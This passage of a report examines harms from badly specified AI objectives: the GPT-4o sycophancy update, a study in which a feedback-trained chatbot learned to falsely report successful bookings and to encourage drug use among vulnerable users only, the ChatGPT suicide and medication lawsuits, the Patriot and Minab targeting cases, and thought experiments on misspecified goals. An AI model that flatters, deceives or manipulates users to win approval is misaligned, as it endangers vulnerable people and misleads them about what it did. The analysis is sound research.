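| Total, all weight on quality | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Total, a quarter of the weight on approval | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Total, half the weight on approval | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply wins once approval has more than about 43% of the weight. If two changes each shift a quarter of the weight to approval, a tester who tries either one alone will see the candid reply win, but the flattering reply will win when both changes are made.

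### The GPT-4o update

Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it had launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

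Adding the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to rate a reply soon after reading it, and bad advice may take weeks to do damage. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, including those about behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of people and compares the results. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

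The company had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage. Training had just pushed the model towards winning approval, so it was likely to score well whether it had become more helpful or only more flattering.

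The update reached all users by Friday, April 25, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about users' mental health.

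The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI had misspecified the task by its own standard, as Boeing had with MCAS. Training raised the scores it was supposed to raise, so nothing malfunctioned. OpenAI's account is credible because a company has little reason to invent a mistake like this. But OpenAI published no measurements separating the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the data contributed.

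### Training on simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this kind of training could go much further. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they retrained it on the ratings, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising.

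In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users of a therapy chatbot described a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs again, and approved of replies that supported it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them.

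Most real users would probably not reward such replies, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of the simulated users responding well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. This behaviour earned the highest score because the two groups approved of different replies. The chatbot did this even when the descriptions didn't say that the user was gullible.

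Attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Adding conventional safety data to the training set helped little, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training, including when 2% of users were vulnerable. Test questions written for a general audience rarely contain the personal details that set off the behaviour. An A/B test might also miss it, because at that rate only 200 of 10,000 users would be vulnerable, and they would be giving the chatbot a thumbs-up.

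Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward it, so the experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. The experiment also used user feedback as the only reward, whereas OpenAI combines feedback with other signals that can limit its effect.

### Flattery and real people

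Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from real people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2026. They tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told the poster otherwise in 51% of cases.

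The forum's voters may be harsher than a sensible friend, so the exact size of the gap means little. The experiments on how people react are more informative. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to be sycophantic or not to be. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

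These participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on such ratings would be rewarding the replies that worsened people's judgement. The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts and measured people's intentions rather than their behaviour. A single conversation about a quarrel also provides little evidence of how months of conversation affect someone who is suicidal.

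OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had made significant progress on reducing sycophancy in its next model, GPT-5 (Fortune, 2025). The company kept GPT-4o available to some users for another six months.

### The lawsuits over suicides

The timing of the deaths matters because people often discuss them together with the April update.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
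| April 11, 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| April 24–25, 2025 | The sycophantic update reaches users |
| April 28–29, 2025 | OpenAI restores the previous version |
| May 31, 2025 | Sam Nelson dies |
| About February 12, 2026 | Bowen Wan dies |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o |

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, in what their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls the first wrongful-death suit against the company. They allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025), they also say it gave him information about ways to harm himself.

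The April update can't have contributed to Raine's death, which happened two weeks earlier. If sycophancy played a part, it was already present in the previous version, which OpenAI later restored as more balanced. That is possible, since the update strengthened an existing tendency, and OpenAI said in its first statement that it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. But the company's admission about the update is not evidence of how it had trained the version Raine used.

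Fortune reports that OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content. The parents also argue that the company could have blocked such conversations, as it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, the most important problem may have been in the rules for responding to a detected crisis, which a better reward signal would not have fixed.

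OpenAI said it was saddened by Raine's death and that ChatGPT has safeguards, such as directing people to crisis helplines. It promised stronger safeguards for long conversations. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had violated the company's terms by getting around the safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT.

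Seven more suits followed that month, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). If OpenAI knew of the danger and accepted it, the harm may have come from indifference rather than a badly specified task.

### The San Francisco proceedings

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate the Raines' case with 11 others, which the Raines had opposed (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). Coordination puts similar cases from several California courts before one judge. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead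 the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

More plaintiffs sued OpenAI in October. One new case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The same week, eight state attorneys general filed suits, following one by Florida in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). A state could win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

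A federal case proceeding separately concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled on whether the case overlapped too much with the state cases, not on what had caused the deaths. In San Francisco, the families were still waiting as of December 1, 2026 to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

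### Advice on epilepsy medication

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle whose death was not a suicide, had epilepsy. Her medication controlled her seizures but sometimes made it hard for her to find words. After Amazon laid her off, she worried that this side effect would hurt her in job interviews, and in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about lowering her dose.

Her parents sued OpenAI on October 27, 2026. *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026) summarises their complaint. They allege that ChatGPT sometimes advised her to talk to her doctor, but also wrote a 25-day plan for stopping the drug and kept encouraging her to follow it. They say it told her not to mention the plan at an appointment, and praised her "very robust avoidance strategy" after she declined a blood test that would have revealed it. When she reported possible seizures,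 it allegedly told her they were only withdrawal symptoms. She had stopped the drug by February 10 and died about two days later.

OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Wan had mostly used GPT-4o. OpenAI's reply is relevant to the risk people face now, but it does not address the claim about her death.

The alleged failure differs from the one in the suicide cases. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice because it has the facts wrong, because no rule stops it from planning changes to a prescription, or because it supports whatever the user seems to want. Praise for avoiding a blood test looks like sycophancy, but mistaking seizures for withdrawal could be a factual error. Such an error would be closer to a malfunction, as this report uses the term, and better reward weights might not have prevented it. According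 to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

The medical evidence linking Wan's death to stopping her medication is fairly strong. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which kills roughly 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy a year, or about 1 in 12,000 in any particular month. Wan's own risk was probably higher, because earlier drugs had failed her. But uncontrolled seizures are the main known risk factor, and she died just after she stopped taking the drug that controlled hers.

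The link between the advice and her decision is weaker, since she wanted to reduce the dose before ChatGPT made a plan. However, WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that the New York Times found at least 158 occasions on which she raised concerns about the reduction. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors, but mostly did not. Since she raised doubts so often, she might well have stopped if the answers had been different.

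Sam Nelson's parents say he died of an accidental overdose after following ChatGPT's medical advice, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from their lawyers. He died a month after OpenAI reversed the April update. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that OpenAI again replied that the version he used was no longer available.

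### What would show that a chatbot caused a suicide

Some ChatGPT users will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025, according to a memorandum from the plaintiffs in the San Francisco Superior Court proceedings. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If users resemble the population as a whole and ChatGPT has no effect on them, about 9,500 of them will die by suicide each year, or about 180 a week.

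Many of those people will also have talked to the chatbot about it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users, or more than a million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. One would therefore expect to find many distressing chat logs followed by a death even if the chatbot were harmless. The number of lawsuits can't show whether the chatbot causes deaths either, because it depends on who finds the logs and hires a lawyer.

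National suicide statistics can't show that chatbots are safe. If ChatGPT raised its American users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 95 more people would die each year, but chance alone moves the country's annual total of around 49,000 up or down by about 220. A chatbot could therefore cause dozens of deaths a year, or prevent dozens by persuading people to seek help, without a visible change in the figures.

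Even if some kind of conversation were proven to raise the risk of death, it would remain uncertain which deaths it had caused, as with the badly ranked hospital patients. If it raised the risk by 50%, the chance that it caused any given death would be a third. The risk would have to double for that chance to reach a half, which is roughly the civil court standard of "more likely than not". A court can also use facts about the individual, and California law requires only that a product was a substantial factor in the harm, so it need not have been the sole cause.

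The complete logs and the person's medical history would show whether suicidal plans came before or after the chatbot's encouragement, and whether the person had been getting help from anyone else. Long periods of wavering would be especially informative, because if the person's intentions repeatedly changed after the chatbot replied, its influence would be hard to dismiss.

OpenAI could test whether training on user ratings led to a harmful reply by replaying the logged conversations, up to that reply, through other versions of the model. If a version trained without user ratings gave the harmful reply in 2% of runs and the released version did so in 40%, the ratings would be a likely cause. If both did so equally often, something else would be at fault. Outsiders can't run this test on a model that OpenAI has withdrawn, so it would probably require a court order or the company's cooperation.

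OpenAI's A/B tests could provide evidence about users in general. Deaths are too rare to compare, since only two or three in a million American users would die by suicide in a week. But about 1,500 in a million would have conversations that week with signs of suicidal planning, enough to detect a 10% difference between two groups of a million. Such a difference might not reflect greater danger, because people may confide more in a friendlier chatbot.

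### Recommendation feeds

Social media feeds used people's reactions to choose content long before chatbots did. A typical feed predicts how likely a user is to watch, like, share or comment on each post, multiplies each prediction by a weight and shows the posts with the highest totals. These forms of engagement are a proxy for interest. If a depressed teenager lingers over posts about despair, a feed that scores only engagement will show the teenager more of them.

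Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In her last six months, she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, about 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. At the end of the inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He found that the content had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

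Walker also found that the platforms' algorithms had at times produced binges of images, videos and text, some of which she had not asked for. The evidence in her case is therefore stronger than in any of the chatbot suits. The evidence that the ranking contributed to her death is somewhat weaker than the evidence that the harmful content did, because she also looked for such material herself, and Walker did not determine what score the algorithms were maximising or how many of the posts she would have seen without them. His phrase "more than minimal" is also consistent with depression being the larger cause. An inquest in England does not decide legal liability, but he later wrote to the companies and the government to urge them to consider separate platforms for children and adults.

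Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 found prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors. Thousands of other claims against Meta, Alphabet, TikTok and a fourth company were pending in a federal court. Meta, which owns Instagram, settled with US states in August. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' accusations against OpenAI resemble the claims Meta settled, including the use of children's data without proper consent. A settlement over a company's general conduct does not show how its feed affected any one child, so it adds little to the coroner's findings about Molly Russell.

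## Automated targeting: Patriot in 2003 and Minab in 2026

Unlike chatbots and hospital scores, weapons are designed to kill, so a death doesn't by itself suggest that a weapon's task was badly specified. This section covers the deaths of people the weapon's users did not mean to hit.

A weapon's specification has to define its targets, either with a rule that software applies in real time or with a list compiled beforehand. An official inquiry found that an overly broad rule contributed to a US missile battery in Kuwait shooting down a British aircraft in 2003. In 2026, US forces struck an Iranian school that an old database entry apparently still labelled as a military site. Nobody has established that AI contributed to that strike.

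### How a Tornado met the criteria for a missile

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects by radar and shoots them down. During the invasion of Iraq, its assigned role was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings.

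Patriot's computer classified an object by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered an identification signal. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

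The identification system, called IFF (identification friend or foe), sends a signal to an aircraft, which replies automatically. The battery could send the encrypted version, Mode 4, and a reply would have prevented the shootdown, but the Tornado did not answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The ground crew had tested the equipment successfully before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission.

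All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board found that this made the accident more likely. Mode 1 might still not have saved this aircraft, because a power failure may have disabled both modes.

The IFF malfunctioned, but the computer applied its classification criteria correctly. Those criteria counted silence as one sign of an enemy, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter is also silent.

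### The minute before firing

The crew had about a minute to decide, or perhaps somewhat longer, since The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Waiting would probably have saved two lives, unlike in Tempe, where the car covered most of its remaining distance during a one-second wait.

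The crew also had little information they could use to check the computer's output. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked alone, not that it fired without people. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado.

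The board found that the crew were fully trained and had followed their rules of engagement, although The Register (2004) quoted a description of the troops as inexperienced. The board faulted the rules, which were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft, and the training, which had neglected false alarms and the specific threats from Iraq. It also criticised the planning of return routes, which had not accounted for the batteries' positions. A British minister told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Hansard, 2004).

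### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

In April 2003, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The two shootdowns killed three people. Fox News reported that, in a separate incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. In its public summary, the board indicates that Patriot mistook White's aircraft for a ballistic missile, but it gives no detailed reconstruction and warns that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes. The full report is classified, so the public evidence about the specification's role is much better for the Tornado than for the F/A-18.

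The panel considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended and probably stopped every one, and none killed anyone in the coalition forces. But the operating procedure was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq there were nine such missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights.

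Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 1 in 20,000, but by the panel's counts, two of the 11 targets Patriots engaged (18%) were friendly aircraft. As with Uber's emergency braking, most alarms can be false when real threats are rare. Suppose a set of criteria catches every anti-radiation missile but also wrongly matches one friendly flight in 20,000. If there is one missile for every 100 friendly flights, 200 of every 201 matches are missiles. If there is only one missile among 41,000 friendly flights, about two in three matches are friendly aircraft. The criteria are just as accurate in the second case, but a crew that trusts them will usually be wrong.

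The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted aircraft to have safe return corridors, air-defence systems to share information better, and the Pentagon to fix Mode 4. Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure.

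A human crew launched the missile at the Tornado, so more control would have helped only if the crew had also had a reason to doubt the symbol on their screen. Even so, SpaceNews took the panel's summary to mean that Patriot had too much autonomy, which is a reasonable reading of the recommendations.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, at the start of a US and Israeli campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April, down from 168. Some accounts still cite at least 175, a figure Iranian officials gave in the first days after the strike.

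The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

On March 11 the newspaper reported, citing officials and others who spoke anonymously, that a US military investigation had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school as a military target. Officers are supposed to check older data against current imagery, and the investigators did not yet know why nobody had caught the error.

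Later reports suggest that the military had chances to catch the error. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets.

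US officials have said much less on the record. President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible", but doubted that there could be a conclusive report. According to Airwars, as of June the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Members of Congress said the investigating officer submitted a report in April, but in July the Pentagon still had not released it and said the investigation was continuing.

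### What is unknown about the AI

Suspicion fell on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, can suggest and rank targets, and lets staff plan a strike in one program. It also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to summarise documents. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. It is therefore plausible that Maven handled the school's entry at some point, but the reports don't show that it chose the school.

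The best available evidence suggests that AI was not to blame for the Minab school strike. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were responsible, and officials thought it unlikely. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials, who explained that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. But the officials were anonymous, the findings were preliminary, and some of Albergotti's account describes normal practice rather than this strike.

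The question came up again in September, when Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which cites "public reports of an AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data" in Minab. They wanted the inspectors to examine three matters:

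- the Minab strike;
- an aborted military interdiction operation, after US intelligence reportedly included false information generated by AI;
- whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed.

The senators also asked for more public disclosure of the findings and criticised the Pentagon for putting AI adoption ahead of governance. Staffing figures give that criticism some support. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

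The letter relies on press reports about Minab, and IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures. The senators' description could also be true even if the AI made no mistake, because any platform or printed list that drew on the official target database would have been "relying on outdated geospatial data".

AI's role is alleged but not established. It is not known whether Maven or any AI model selected the school, ranked it or summarised information about it, or whether AI contributed indirectly by producing targets faster than people could check them. Fairly strong evidence supports the claims that the data was outdated and that the US was responsible, including satellite images and accounts from sources who spoke to several news organisations.

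### Faulty software or faulty decisions

| | Tornado, 2003 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in defining the target | Criteria broad enough to fit a friendly aircraft | A label that was years out of date |
| Who or what applied it | Patriot's computer, then its crew | Central Command officers; any AI role is unestablished |
| Time to object | About a minute | Years to correct the database, and normally a day or two for a final review |
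| Check that could have prevented it | A working IFF reply | A comparison with recent imagery |
| Main evidence | Published summary of an official inquiry | Anonymous accounts of an unreleased investigation |

Blaming the software is most persuasive for Patriot, although people chose the criteria it used. The crew followed their rules and believed a display that was wrong, and they had no practical way to discover that the criteria behind it were too broad. The Cove draws the lesson that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them". That moves responsibility from the crew to whoever set the criteria and kept them for a war in which nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The remedy still includes changing the software.

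The case against the people involved is stronger for Minab. They had far more time, and the reported warnings identified what to check. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. An opinion article in Reason argues more generally that AI is a tool for what governments already wanted to do, so governments are to blame. This kind of error can also happen without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to pick a target in Belgrade, and the resulting air strike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people.

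Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. That depends on the AI's data and instructions. A model with current satellite images and an instruction to look for civilians might well have flagged the building. A model that ranked entries from the target database by military value would have repeated the wrong label and might have moved the building up the list.

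The reported failures also include design faults that would remain even if the Pentagon disciplined every officer involved. The analyst's tool did not pass its notes to the target database, and commanders could approve a target despite a warning that its data were old. If the reports are accurate, the targeting process did not require old entries to be checked again before a strike.

Such a rule might take little work to follow. Suppose one listed site in 1,000 passes into civilian use each year. A list of 1,000 targets based on seven-year-old data would then contain about seven civilian sites, whether a person or a model chose from it. If comparing one site with recent imagery took an hour, 25 analysts could check the whole list in a 40-hour week. Finding the analysts might be harder, since Shanahan said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

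## Thought experiments and simulations of lethal side effects

Nobody died in any of the cases in this section. Some are stories that philosophers and AI researchers made up, and others are tests of real software. The stories are useful because the author decides what the task leaves out and lets everything else work perfectly, which never happens in a real accident. They can't show how often badly specified tasks kill people.

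### A wish to save someone from a fire

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone in a wheelchair is outside a burning building where their mother is trapped. They own an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so they use a photo to identify her and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

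In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a user asks a wish-granting device to get their mother far away from the center of a burning building. The building explodes and throws her out, which kills her but satisfies the request, because the user specified distance instead of safety. The user could forbid explosions, but the mother could still fall out of a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because people can't predict which of their values they will need to judge a plan they haven't thought of.

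The story also depends on how strongly the device optimises. Suppose that without it, there is a 10% chance that a firefighter carries the mother 50 metres from the centre and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion throws her 200 metres. Otherwise she stays about 5 metres from the centre. The device weights the chance of each outcome by the probability that it doesn't reset. If that probability is proportional to distance, the firefighter rescues her about 53% of the time, and a rescue is 25,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than a rescue only if the probability of not resetting is more than 100,000 times as high at 200 metres as at 50. Weaker optimisation makes the explosion much less likely, but it leaves her in the fire nearly half the time.

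### Paperclips, tumours and oceans

In the best-known example, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and it turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

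Bostrom used the example of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips to argue that great intelligence doesn't have to come with humanlike motives, and that well-meaning programmers could make a big mistake in choosing a goal. He wasn't predicting that anyone would ask an AI to do this. The goal has no upper limit, so no number of paperclips is enough.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell builds his examples around goals that most people would support. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), people ask a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once, which is the fastest way to find a cure. In an example from his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, governments ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic. They know that objectives can go wrong, so they insist on non-toxic by-products and no harm to fish. The machine finds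 a chemical reaction that meets these conditions but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates.

Russell criticizes what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people supply an objective and the machine works out the method. *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, an online summary of the talks, says that the machine won't detect that an objective is ill-considered.

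An AI system less capable than a superintelligence could make the same mistake. *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (Summers Stay, 2018) quotes computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's example of a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible. The car might drive at 125 mph and endanger everyone on the way.

### A factory and a hospital on one power supply

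In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the common structure of these stories into a theorem. In their model, people value a set of attributes of the world that all draw on limited resources, and a robot's score counts only some of them. If the robot keeps raising its score and the world eventually settles into a stable state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its minimum.

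As long as an attribute missing from the score is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly, use the freed resources for something the score counts, and score higher. The world can therefore settle only when every missing attribute is at its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed that has four attributes and a limit on the sum of their squares. With two attributes, the same formula could describe a controller that divides 100 megawatts between a factory and a hospital. Making *x* units of goods takes *x*² megawatts, and providing *y* units of care takes *y*², so *x*² + *y*² can't exceed 100. People value *x* + *y*, but the controller's score is *x* alone.

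| Power to factory and hospital (MW) | Goods (the score) | Care | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 92 (start) | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 36 and 64 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 50 and 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 64 and 36 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 92 and 8 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 100 and 0 (end) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The controller does good at first, and a tester who stopped the trial at an even split would conclude that it worked. The last megawatt it takes from the hospital adds only 0.05 units of goods and removes one unit of care. If people valued care a hundred times as much, the controller would do the same thing, because care isn't in its score.

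The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The score leaves out at least one thing people value, and nobody changes the score later.
- Everything people value uses limited shared resources, so past some point more of one thing means less of another.
- More of each thing is always better, and the score always rises with the things it counts.
- The system can keep going until it reaches the highest possible score, and nothing else restrains it.

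Even then, the result may not be bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving a missing attribute to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Their proof that total value can fall arbitrarily low needs two more conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. In the table, care cannot fall below zero, so the damage is limited.

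The shared resource matters most in practice, because a hospital with its own generator would be safe from this controller. The theorem describes trade-offs rather than errors, so it fits some of the real cases poorly. MCAS acted on a false reading and wasn't sacrificing passengers to get more of something else. Liver allocation is a closer match, because patients compete for the same organs.

### How much a safe goal would have to contain

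Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, don't need the shared resource. They study objectives that score only outcomes, and ask how much information about people's preferences such an objective must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it. Their answer is a lower bound:

*bits of information ≥ D ÷ p*

Here *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* grows with the gap between acceptable performance and the performance that results from maximising a random goal. If acceptable performance is 0.5 on the paper's scale and a random goal gives about 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective must then contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

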